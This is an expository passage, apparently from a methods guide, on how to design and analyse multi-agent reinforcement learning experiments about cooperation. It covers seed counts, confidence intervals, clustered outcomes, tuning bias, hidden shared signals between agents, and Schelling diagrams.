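A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and a run is one complete training of a group of agents from one seed. Weis and colleagues trained their agents from ten seeds, and Meulemans and colleagues used only five in some experiments. Whether five or ten runs are enough depends on how much the outcome varies between runs.

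### Why runs differ

Two groups of agents can use the same algorithm in the same game and still learn different things, because they may start with different network weights or table entries and they explore at different moments. Even a fixed seed does not always reproduce a run exactly, because graphics processors and machine-learning software add small random differences, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*.

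The order of experience matters as well. Suppose a Q-learner in the cap game counts only the immediate reward, has a learning rate of 0.5 and estimates the value of giving at 2. It gives in two rounds, and its partner gives in one of them. If the partner gives in the second round, the rewards are 0 and then 3, so the estimate falls to 1 and returns to 2. If the partner gives in the first round, the same two rewards come in the opposite order, and the estimate rises to 2.5 and then falls to 1.25. The partner then learns from what the Q-learner does next, so a small difference can grow.

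In a game with one stable outcome, learning tends to correct such differences, and the payoffs from many runs scatter around a single value, often in roughly a bell curve. If there are several stable outcomes, runs may settle on different ones, and the payoffs form clusters.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents remember only whether both cooperated in the last round. Over a range of settings, always defecting and grim trigger are both stable. Suppose Bill currently always defects and Rose plays grim trigger. Each agent's best response is to switch to the other's strategy, so they end up cooperating if Bill switches first and defecting if Rose does. When agents switch straight to their best response and who switches first is random, each outcome has a probability of one half.

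Across all starting points, a quarter of these idealised agents reach grim trigger. If they adjust gradually instead, the share can range from one sixteenth to three quarters, depending on the payoffs and settings. Martucci and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs for each combination of settings and measured the share that reached grim trigger. An average payoff would have described these results poorly because it falls between the two outcomes that the runs reach.

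The payoffs can also determine how much the starting point matters. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) studies Q-learners whose reputations affect their learning. When the dilemma is stronger, these agents end up with either high or low cooperation, depending on how they start.

Results can form clusters even when an agent learns alone. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes 1,000 runs of a deep Q-learner that had to drive a car up a hill. The mean return was about −425, but most runs ended near −450 and a smaller group ended near −250.

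### The average outcome and the share of runs that cooperate

In the cap game, an average cooperation index of 0.5 over ten runs could mean that five pairs always cooperate and five always defect, or that all ten pairs play at random. A study should therefore report both the average payoff and the share of runs in which the agents cooperate. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) similarly lists the mean welfare alongside the number of seeds in which a coherently moving pattern formed.

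A share based on a few runs is very uncertain. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true share.

If seven of ten runs cooperate, the Wilson interval is about 40% to 89%, so the algorithm's true cooperation rate could be below half or close to nine in ten. With 70 of 100 runs, the interval narrows to 60–78%. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when all runs have the same outcome, because the interval then has zero width. For ten cooperating runs out of ten, it gives exactly 100%, while the Wilson interval is 72–100%. For five out of five, the Wilson interval is 57–100%.

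Comparisons between conditions are even less certain. Suppose seven of ten runs cooperate with one training method and three of ten with another. If both methods were equally likely to produce cooperation, a gap at least this large would appear about 18% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test.

Small experiments can also miss an outcome. If 10% of runs end in cooperation, the chance that none of seven runs does is 0.9⁷, or 48%. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If none of seven runs ends in cooperation, the 95% Wilson interval for the cooperation rate extends to 35%.

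Pant and Yu seem to have met this problem. In one of their environments, four algorithms earned returns 59% to 93% lower in a ten-seed extension than in the original seven seeds. Pant and Yu suspected that most of the original runs had come from a high-earning cluster. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives a single-agent example in which about 5% of runs ended very badly. A set of ten runs had a 60% chance of including none of these, and it took about 30 runs to estimate the average accurately.

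Measuring the share of runs that learn a task can take far more seeds than measuring average success. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two single agents, one with a memory and one without, on a set of mazes. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in their average success takes 11 seeds. Detecting the same difference in the share of runs that learn the task takes 93, because each run then contributes only a yes or a no.

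Averages lose this advantage when runs form tight clusters. If every run of the cap game ends with a payoff of either 1 or 3, the average is 1 + 2p, where p is the share of runs that cooperate. The average then contains the same information as the share, so measuring it takes just as many runs.

### What counts as one observation

Two agents that trained together are not independent observations, since one may learn to cooperate because the other learned to punish defection. If seven of ten pairs cooperate, counting them as 14 cooperating agents out of 20 would shrink the Wilson interval from 40–89% to 48–85%, even though there are still only ten pairs.

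In the price-cut test in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick reports that 36% of price cuts were unprofitable, with a 95% interval of 30–43%. This interval treats all 200 cuts as independent, but they came from only 100 pairs of agents. If both agents in a pair always gave the same result, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the Wilson interval would be about 27–46%. Frick could account for the dependence by resampling pairs instead of individual agents.

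The same rule applies to larger groups. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates populations of 2,500 selfish learners that all play one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each population counts as one observation in a test of whether populations learn to cooperate.

More test episodes cannot replace more training runs either. *TANDEM* (2026), a study of multi-agent training methods, trained one policy per method and tested each in 100 new episodes. Its statistical test compares only those policies, and the study presents its results as conditional on that one training seed. A hundred episodes can measure one trained group's behavior precisely, but training with another seed might have produced quite different behavior.

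The same problem arises when researchers rematch agents by pairing frozen agents from different runs. Ten runs of the cap game yield ten Bills and ten Roses, which form 90 pairs that never trained together. But each run contributes to 18 of those pairs, so one unusual run can shift the result a great deal. A confidence interval should therefore come from resampling the ten runs, not the 90 pairs.

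### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Many reinforcement learning studies now report an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues introduced the practice to compare algorithms reliably across a large set of tasks with only three to ten runs per task. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, it stops extreme scores on a few games from dominating the result.

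When runs of a single game fall into clusters, the interquartile mean can discard the result that matters most. Suppose 4 of 20 runs in the cap game cooperate and earn 3 per agent, while the other 16 defect and earn 1. The mean is 1.4. The interquartile mean drops the five highest and five lowest scores, including all four cooperating runs, and averages the remaining ten to get 1.0. If 16 runs cooperated instead, it would be 3.0 and would leave out the four that defected.

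*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* raises a similar objection. The interquartile mean drops the worst runs, which hides a real weakness when an algorithm occasionally fails badly, so it is most useful across collections of environments.

In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found that a third gave no measure of uncertainty. They recommend ten training runs, 95% confidence intervals, and the interquartile mean for combining results across tasks. Their protocol is for teams with a common reward, where one number describes how well the whole group did, and they name this focus as a limitation. Agents with private rewards each have their own return, so a study of them also needs to report each agent's return in each run.

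*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style guide, draws the broader lesson from Agarwal and colleagues' work that researchers should report uncertainty. It also recommends reporting the worst outcomes in safety-critical tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues also proposed the score distribution, which suits clustered results better. It shows the share of runs that exceeded each possible score. In the example with four cooperating runs, 20% of runs exceed every score from 1 up to just below 3. The curve is flat across that range, which shows the gap between the clusters.

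Researchers often use a bootstrap interval to show the uncertainty of an average. They draw n values at random from the payoffs of their n runs, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculate the mean. They repeat this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the means forms the interval. For the 20 runs with a mean of 1.4, the interval is about 1.1 to 1.8.

A bootstrap can only reuse outcomes already observed. If seven runs all earn 1, every resample also has a mean of 1, and the bootstrap interval has zero width. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals worked well with as few as ten runs per task, but they were combining scores from 26 tasks. They warn that the method is less useful for a single task with few runs.

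Even an accurate interval for the mean payoff does not describe how runs vary. If 20% of 2,000 runs cooperated, the interval would be about 1.36 to 1.44, but no run would have earned a payoff in that range.

### Testing for clusters

Plotting every run's payoff is often enough to reveal clusters. When payoffs are noisy, Hartigan's dip test can help check whether an apparent gap is more than chance. The test uses a curve showing, for each payoff, the share of runs that earned that much or less. The curve gets steeper up to the most common payoffs and then flattens out if there is a single cluster, but if there are two, it levels off in the gap and then rises steeply again.

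The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest curve that has only one peak. If half the runs earn exactly 1 and half earn exactly 3, the dip is 0.25, the highest possible value. If only 4 of 20 runs earn 3, the dip is 0.10, so the test is less likely to detect a small cluster. A low p-value means that a dip this large would be unlikely if there were only one cluster.

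Pant and Yu applied the test to three related algorithms in one environment of their platform, with 16 results for each. Some runs had returns of around 2,500 to 3,400, while others had returns of around 42,000 to 117,000.

| Algorithm | Dip | p-value | Rejects a single cluster at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATD3 | 0.142 | 0.0036 | Yes |
| MADDPG | 0.139 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| M3DDPG | 0.088 | 0.349 | No |

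Pant and Yu claim two clusters only for the first two algorithms, even though all three plots looked similar. This is sensible, but they go too far when they describe the third algorithm's results as having a single peak. A p-value of 0.349 means the test did not find convincing evidence of two clusters, but with 16 results it could easily have missed them. Pant and Yu also ran the test because the results already looked clustered, which makes low p-values less surprising than in a test planned beforehand.

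A bigger problem is that the 16 values tested for each algorithm combine results from private, weighted and common rewards. Combining different conditions can create clusters. If every private-reward run of the cap game earned 1 and every common-reward run earned 3, the combined results would have two clusters, even though each type of reward had only one outcome. The tests therefore do not show that agents with private rewards sometimes cooperate and sometimes fail to.

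Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations show how this could happen with a less obvious difference between runs. When all learners had the same learning rate, the population ended up always defecting, but when learning rates varied widely, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. Anyone who combined the two sets of results would see two clusters and might wrongly attribute them to chance.

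### Choosing the threshold

The share of runs counted as cooperative depends on the threshold researchers choose. Suppose ten runs of the cap game have cooperation indices of 0.05, 0.10, 0.45, 0.52, 0.58, 0.62, 0.71, 0.83, 0.95 and 0.98. Seven runs count as cooperative at a threshold of 0.5, five at 0.6, and three at 0.8. A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can report almost any of these counts.

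The threshold should therefore be fixed before training begins and set clearly above the score for random play, which is 0.5 in this game. If the runs form well-separated clusters, any threshold in the gap between them gives the same count. Otherwise, a study can report the count at several thresholds.

Researchers also need to decide in advance when training stops. Many reinforcement learning studies treat an agent as fully trained once its reward has stayed above a certain level. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* rejects this rule because requiring a certain reward could amount to requiring high prices. Frick instead trained every pair for the same number of periods and studied their behaviour at the end.

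### Failed runs

Training runs sometimes crash because a calculation produces an invalid number. Leaving these runs out can change the result considerably. Suppose three of ten runs crash and five of the other seven cooperate. The cooperation rate is 71% among the runs that finished but 50% among all ten. If the three crashed runs would all have cooperated, the rate among all ten would have been 80%. Reporting the number of crashes and the range from 50% to 80% shows readers how much the crashes could affect the result.

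Researchers rarely report this. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating AI agents. None reported the number of failed or skipped attempts alongside the main score. These were mostly single attempts at a task, not whole training runs, but omitting them without a count has the same effect as omitting runs.

Pant and Yu are more open about failures. They mark combinations of algorithm and environment that produce invalid numbers, exclude them from averages, and use a separate symbol for runs that were too slow to finish. Excluding failures is still a problem when they depend on the type of reward. In an environment with six agents, three algorithms failed in every run with weighted or common rewards, but some runs with private rewards did not. An average across environments would include this environment for private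 rewards and omit it for the others.

In a shorter experiment, all 135 runs of these algorithms failed at the same training step, whatever the reward. The failures therefore came from a numerical problem in the algorithms and are not evidence about whether the agents would have cooperated.

Researchers can also introduce bias by focusing on the runs that worked. After the price-cut test, Frick examined in detail only the cases where the cut was unprofitable. This is a reasonable way to study how punishment works, but Frick warns that looking only at those cases would overstate how reliably the algorithms learn to collude.

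### Tuning

Before the main experiment, researchers usually try several learning rates, exploration rates and other settings. If they report the best result from this search, they will tend to overstate how often the agents cooperate. Suppose they try 20 settings with five runs each, and the true rate of cooperation is 30% of runs for every setting. There is a 46% chance that at least one setting will lead to cooperation in four or five of its runs.

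The usual remedy is to choose the settings with one group of seeds and measure the result with another. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends using at least five seeds for tuning and listing the seeds in both groups. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this practice and uses at least 1,000 seeds in its main experiments. Five tuning seeds may still be too few to identify the best settings. In simulated experiments, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that conclusions varied more when researchers chose settings with three seeds than with 100.

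Choosing settings by the agents' combined payoff biases results towards cooperation. Running the chosen settings on new seeds gives a fair estimate of how often those settings lead to cooperation, but it does not remove this bias. Frick found that changing the settings mainly changed the share of cases that passed the price-cut test, so the choice of settings could largely determine the headline result. A study of self-interested learning should report results for all the settings it tried, or choose each agent's settings by that agent's own payoff alone.

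Choosing when to test the agents can have the same effect. Gorsane and colleagues recommend evaluating the best joint policy found at any point in training, which makes sense for a team with a common reward. But memoryless Q-learners can alternate between cooperation and defection, and testing them at their highest-scoring moment would nearly always show them cooperating. For agents with private rewards, it is safer to average over a period at the end of training whose length is fixed in advance.

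## Could a hidden shared signal explain the cooperation?

Training code often links agents that a study calls independent, so agents can cooperate in every run without having learned to do so from their own payoffs alone. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) train agents in nine social dilemmas with independent PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method), but in the runs shown in their main training curves, all the agents share one policy network.

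### How agents become linked

Most links come from ordinary programming choices, and some favour cooperation much more than others.

- Partner payoffs in the reward. In the cap game, giving becomes the selfish choice once an agent's weight on its partner's payoff exceeds one third. Partner payoffs can also enter through the update rule, as they do in LOLA.
- A bonus that agents receive only if all of them succeed. If Bill and Rose each get an extra 2 when both give, mutual giving pays 5 and giving becomes the best response to giving. Each agent still receives its own number, so the reward looks private in the code.
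- Other agents' payoffs in the observation. These do not change what an agent is trying to maximise, but they can reveal who defected and so make punishment possible. They add nothing in the cap game, where an agent can work out its partner's move from its own payoff. They matter more when there are many agents or when actions are hidden.
- A critic that learns from everyone's data. If the critic predicts each agent's own return, the extra data mainly make learning steadier. As Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, point out, such agents still optimise their own returns. If it predicts the group's average return, agents get credit for raising that average, as they would with a common reward.
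- One network for all players. Every update changes all of their policies at once.
- Rewards normalised across the group. Dividing all payoffs by one long-run scale leaves each agent's preferences unchanged, but the agents' updates grow and shrink together, which may help them change policy at the same time. Subtracting the group's average in every round favours defection instead. A lone giver then scores −2, a lone keeper scores 2, and both score 0 whenever they make the same choice.
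- Settings chosen by team score. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) uses this link deliberately. Agents learn from individual rewards, but an additional network also shapes those rewards, and an evolutionary search selects that network by how well the group does.

### One network for both players

When Bill and Rose use the same Q-table and never explore, as in the simplest version of Bertrand and colleagues' proof, they always make the same choice, so the payoffs of 4 and 0 never occur:

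| What the partner does | Payoff from giving | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Gives regardless | 3 | 4 |
| Keeps regardless | 0 | 1 |
| Always makes the same choice | 3 | 1 |

An independent learner should keep its cap whatever the other agent does. If the other agent gives, the learner gets 4 for keeping and 3 for giving, and if the other agent keeps, it gets 1 for keeping and 0 for giving. Agents that share a value table make the same choice, so they compare 3 for both giving with 1 for both keeping, and they give. Agents with a common reward make the same comparison when their choices match.

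The effect is weaker when the agents' choices do not always match. Suppose one network makes both agents give with probability q, and each draws its action independently. Each agent's average payoff is

3q² + 4q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 2q.

Agents will learn to give if the training method changes q for both of them and compares their average payoffs before and after, as evolutionary search can. A standard policy-gradient method scores each agent's action by the payoff it brought, given what the partner did in that round. Giving earns 1 less than keeping, whatever the partner did, so the same network learns to keep if it has no memory.

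This may be why Guo and colleagues' agents often earned much less with individual rewards than with a common one, even though they shared a network. Q-learning falls between these two cases. Exploration produces some rounds in which a lone keeper earns 4, but whenever the highest-valued action in the table changes, it changes for both players at once. Separate learners have to synchronize on their own, as in the cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza describe.

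The same reasoning applies when a researcher tunes the agents by trying several learning rates and giving both agents the same one each time, because the agents again change together. Even choosing the rate by Bill's payoff alone favours cooperation, since Bill gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. To avoid this, the researcher must vary Bill's settings while holding Rose's fixed.

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared shared and partly separate networks under private reward. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and received its own average payoff. In one version, a single deep Q-network controlled all the agents. In the other, ten separate networks each controlled a random group of 90. They ran each condition with 30 seeds.

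Cooperation was much lower with ten networks. To compare the versions, Weng and Lee looked for the harshest payoffs at which cooperation stayed above a chosen level. They set this level at 55% for the single network but had to lower it to 15% for the grouped version.

Weng and Lee emphasise a different result, concluding that sharing one network makes cooperation fragile. With the single network, cooperation fell steadily as exploration increased, and it survived only under increasingly mild payoffs. With ten networks, it regained some of its tolerance for harsh payoffs at high exploration. Their conclusion can hold even though sharing also raises the overall level of cooperation, which matters more for a claim of implicit cooperation. All four of an agent's neighbours use its policy when there is one network, but only about one neighbour in ten does when agents are randomly divided among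 ten networks.

However, each of the ten networks also learned from only a tenth of the agents, and less experience can by itself make agents perform worse, even in teams with a common goal. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) found that sharing parameters raised average returns in every set of tasks except simple matrix games, and attributed the gain to each network learning from more experience. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), giving each agent its own networks cut the median win rate on one StarCraft map from 90.6% to 13.0%. The gains from sharing help explain why so many researchers share networks by default.

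A drop in cooperation after separating the networks could therefore come from breaking the link or from giving each network less data. One way to distinguish these explanations is to train ten Bills and ten Roses in ten separate games, one of each per game, with one network for all the Bills and another for all the Roses. Each network then learns from ten agents' experience, but no agent plays against its own policy.

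### Experiments that change only the signal

A more direct test is to add one signal to learners that are otherwise the same. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) does this with households that schedule their appliances and pay more for electricity when demand is high. For example, suppose two households prefer the same time and pay $500 each if both use it. If one moves to another time, it pays $550, including the cost of inconvenience, and the other pays $250. The total falls from $1,000 to $800, but neither household wants to be the one to move. If the situation repeats, they can take turns moving, which is an equilibrium when they are patient enough.

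Perera and colleagues added a bonus that an agent receives under three conditions:

- It paid more than its best response would have cost.
- Its own cost was below its recent average.
- The others' costs were also below average.

The agents calculate the bonus from total demand and prices, which are public. A scenario with two households and four appliances had two equilibria. Agents without the bonus tended towards the worse one, while agents with it found the better one more often.

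A simplified population model gave a similar result. When players were barely patient enough for taking turns to be an equilibrium, most of the 1,000 simulated populations failed to cooperate without the bonus but learned to take turns with it. The bonus changed which of the game's pure equilibria the populations reached, but not the equilibria themselves.

The agents are decentralised, since no household sees another's bill or sends a message. But they do not learn from private reward, because the bonus ties each agent's reward to the others' costs. The bonus also dominates the learning signal. When an agent earns it, the training formula gives the bonus a weight of 0.99 and the agent's own cost a weight of 0.01.

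In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards study a bonus that agents receive only if all of them succeed. Two agents move around a small grid with two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each earns another 1 if both doors open. For both doors to open, the first agent must drop the key for the second. The second agent cannot see whether another agent left the key there.

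In the basic version, agents trained with any of the nine algorithms opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. When the agents could also observe their own last action, ordinary policy-gradient agents learned to share the key, though unreliably. Malenfant and Richards then removed one part of these agents' reward at a time. With only the individual reward, the agents never opened both doors, and whichever reached the key first took its reward. With only the collective reward, they sometimes opened both doors, but much less often than with both rewards.

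The individual reward therefore helped the agents learn to open doors, while the collective reward gave them a reason to drop the key. An agent that has opened its door loses nothing by dropping the key, so this task is not a true dilemma, but cooperation still disappeared without the collective reward.

The label "decentralised" also needs checking, because the successful policy-gradient agents in this task shared one policy network, although they had separate critics. The independent PPO agents had separate policy networks and failed. Several other methods with a joint policy network also failed, so sharing one was not enough for success. The experiment cannot show whether sharing was necessary, because the algorithms differed in other ways too.

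Agents can also reward each other directly. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called MATE, in which an agent whose situation has improved sends its neighbours a token that adds to their reward. A neighbour that is also doing well enough sends back a positive token. Otherwise it sends a negative one, which lowers the first agent's reward.

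Altmann and colleagues worked out how this changes a prisoner's dilemma. With tokens worth 2, the cap game becomes:

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 7, 7 | 2, 2 |
| **Bill keeps** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

When both agents give, each receives a token and a positive reply. When only one gives, the agent that keeps sends a token and gets a negative reply, so its reward falls from 4 to 2, while the giver's reward rises from 0 to 2. Giving is now better whatever the partner does.

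Phan and colleagues trained the same independent actor-critic agents with and without tokens in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using 20 runs for each method. The agents without tokens ended up defecting. Agents that exchanged tokens cooperated when they judged their situation by their expected future rewards as well as by whether their latest reward was above average. When they considered only the latest reward, they also defected.

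In another test, one agent stopped participating in the token exchange. Cooperation fell in a four-agent coin-collecting game but stayed above the level without tokens. In a twelve-agent harvesting game, the change made no clear difference, so a signal shared among most of the agents can sustain cooperation even if one agent's reward is entirely private.

The tokens do not reveal an agent's payoffs, but a defector can still infer from a negative reply that its partner is doing badly. In Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, agents exchange information about the rewards themselves. If each agent's average reward equals its latest payoff and only one agent gives its cap, this exchange swaps their payoffs, so the giver learns from a reward of 4 and the keeper from a reward of 0.

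Agents can still have a shared signal when their rewards are hidden from each other. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents that had separate networks and could see each other's observations and actions, but not each other's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, used the same model to estimate the others' rewards, and included these estimates in its learning objective.

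In one game, three of five agents must each lose 1 in reward to pull a lever so that the other two can leave through a door and earn 10 each. Ordinary PPO agents never pulled the lever. The best agents that used estimated rewards reached the maximum total of 17, as did agents that knew the true rewards. In a harvesting game, where the rewards were harder to estimate, the best agents that used estimates earned twice as much in total as ordinary PPO agents but less than agents that knew the true rewards.

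### The reward ablation

To test whether a shared signal leaks through the reward, researchers use an ablation, which changes or removes one part of a system to see what that part does. They train agents under private, weighted and common reward, keeping the algorithm, networks, training length and tuning method the same. They then score every agent on the game's original payoffs.

Scoring agents on their training rewards would be misleading. If both agents always give in the cap game, each earns a payoff of 3. If the training reward also includes half the partner's payoff, each agent's reward is 4.5, so the same behaviour would look 50% better.

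Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by having agents exchange parts of their rewards, which leaves the group's total unchanged. They varied how much another agent's payoff counted relative to an agent's own. The table gives the mean returns in four of their nine environments:

| Environment | Private reward | Others count one quarter | Others count one half | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
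| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 164 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 726 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 505 |

In Coins, agents can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. In Coop Mining, they can mine iron alone or work together to mine gold. In Clean Up, apples grow only if an agent cleans the river. In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away.

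Agents in all nine environments needed some reward exchange to do well, but the amount varied. In Clean Up, weighting other agents' rewards at a quarter of an agent's own raised the return from 0 to 1,260, so a small amount of hidden reward sharing could produce most of the cooperation a study reports. In Gift Refinement, the same weight produced only about a third of the return under common reward.

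Agents with a common reward do not always earn the most. In Clean Up, the best agents gave others' payoffs a weight of one half and earned almost twice as much as agents with a common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that a common reward makes it harder for agents to tell which of their actions helped. Private-reward agents could therefore match common-reward agents simply because the common-reward agents learned badly, so experiments should test several weights.

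Changing the reward can also change its size, which affects how quickly agents learn. Mohamed and colleagues included a control that rescales an agent's own reward without using any information about the others. In their harvesting game, this control had the highest score on a measure that combines total return with fairness. Without the control, they might have concluded that concern for others caused an improvement that came from rescaling alone.

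Their results also depended on how they chose the settings. They selected settings on three seeds and tested them on eight new ones, once choosing by total return and once by a measure that also includes fairness. In Clean Up, choosing by total return favoured agents that saw the others' true rewards, while choosing by the measure with fairness favoured agents that used estimates. The most productive group collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent got none. A group that shared the work and the apples almost equally collected about 12% fewer.

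### Removing the remaining links

If agents with private rewards cooperate, researchers should next remove the other links between them one at a time. They can give each agent its own network, starting weights and stored experience, and then its own critic and reward normalisation. They should also remove the other agents' payoffs from each agent's observations, and choose each agent's settings by its own payoff while keeping its partner's settings fixed.

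Removing links one at a time can miss a leak. If a shared network and a shared critic are each enough to produce cooperation, removing only one would change nothing. The experiment should therefore include agents with no links, and then restore each link separately.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents cooperate under weighted and common reward, but not private reward | Partner payoffs in the reward produced the cooperation |
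| Private-reward agents stop cooperating when they get separate networks | The shared network produced the cooperation, or the separate networks had too little data |
| Private-reward agents stop cooperating when each agent's settings are chosen separately | The choice of settings favoured cooperation |
| Agents do not cooperate under any reward | The algorithm may be unable to learn the task, so the test says little about self-interest |
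| Private-reward agents still cooperate without any links | A shared signal is not needed, but the environment, the payoffs or untried moves could still explain the result |

Ten runs per condition may be too few to distinguish these patterns. If all ten common-reward runs cooperate but only seven of ten private-reward runs do, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21.

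## Could the environment or the shape of the payoffs explain it?

Agents that cooperate under private reward, with no links between them, may never have faced a dilemma. In the fish pond example, an agent may take only one fish per round because that leaves it more fish later, and its restraint would look like cooperation. A pair's average payoff can also rise without cooperation if one agent gains more by exploiting the other than the other loses.

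### The Schelling diagram

In 1973, the economist Thomas Schelling analysed choices between two options where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose each. A Schelling diagram shows whether such a choice is a dilemma. The horizontal axis gives the number of other agents that cooperate. One curve shows what an agent earns by cooperating, and the other shows what it earns by defecting. Defecting is the selfish choice wherever its curve is higher.

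With two agents, each curve has only two points. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, compare three standard games, and their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the cap game:

| Game | If the partner defects | If the partner cooperates | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperating pays 0, defecting 1 | Cooperating pays 3, defecting 4 | Fear and greed |
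| Stag Hunt | Cooperating pays 0, defecting 1 | Cooperating pays 4, defecting 3 | Fear |
| Chicken | Cooperating pays 1, defecting 0 | Cooperating pays 3, defecting 4 | Greed |

Fear means an agent gets more reward by defecting than by cooperating when the others defect, and greed means the same is true when they cooperate. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extended these ideas to larger groups in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They call a game a social dilemma if an agent gets more reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it alone cooperates, and if fear or greed gives it some reason to defect.

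This definition includes the Stag Hunt, where an agent with a cooperative partner gets the most reward by cooperating too. Two such agents need no memory or threat of punishment to cooperate. A study can therefore report cooperation in a "social dilemma" when each agent just chose the action that gave it the most reward.

The diagram has to compare what one agent would earn from each choice while the others' choices stay the same. Comparing cooperators with defectors in the same group can give a different answer. In Chicken, an agent that cooperates while its partner defects earns 1, and it would earn 0 if it defected too, so cooperating is in its own interest. Comparing its 1 with its partner's 4 would make defecting look better.

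### Drawing the diagram from trained agents

In the cap game, we can read both curves from the payoff table. In a game where agents walk around a map, no single action counts as cooperation, so researchers have to produce whole policies that cooperate or defect and then measure what each earns.

Hughes and colleagues did this for two games that many later studies use, Harvest and Clean Up (the river-cleaning game described earlier). In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have picked bare. The researchers created cooperators in Harvest by stopping some agents from picking apples where few remained. They created defectors in Clean Up by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the remaining agents a small group reward to encourage cleaning. This reward is a shared signal, but that isn't a problem here because they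 used it only to produce cooperators for comparison.

The payoffs in Clean Up reward greed. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), an agent earned more by defecting than by cooperating when its four partners all cooperated.

In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues used agents trained with a common reward as cooperators and agents trained with private rewards as defectors. In six of their nine environments, including all three versions of Harvest, agents had an incentive to defect if others defected (fear), but did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated. In the open version of Harvest, a single defector did serious damage by taking the last apple in a patch.

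A diagram from one study may not apply to a similarly named game in another. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on hidden-rule versions of Harvest and Clean Up in *OpenSocialJax*. They drew the diagrams by telling some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. In their Harvest, an agent scored more by defecting, however many others cooperated. In their Clean Up, a lone cooperator among defectors scored more than an agent in a group where everyone defected, as in Chicken.

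The diagram also depends on how well the particular policies it compares play. In Coins, an agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, and its partner loses 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. Coins is one of the six environments where agents scored higher by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting. This is surprising, because an agent whose partner takes only coins of its own colour should gain by taking both colours. The likely reason is that the trained defectors collected coins less efficiently than the cooperators, so a better defector could reverse the result.

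### Scarcity and aggression

Leibo and colleagues showed how much agents' behaviour can depend on the environment. In their game Gathering, two independent deep Q-learners collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. They can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only use is to leave more apples for the agent that fires. Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps under each of many settings, varying how fast apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out.

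Agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, agents left each other alone because firing would have gained them nothing. This isn't evidence that they had learned to cooperate.

Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful policies from the plentiful settings against aggressive ones from the scarce settings, and built a payoff table for each level of scarcity and removal time. Most of the tables that met their conditions for a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, but some settings produced no dilemma.

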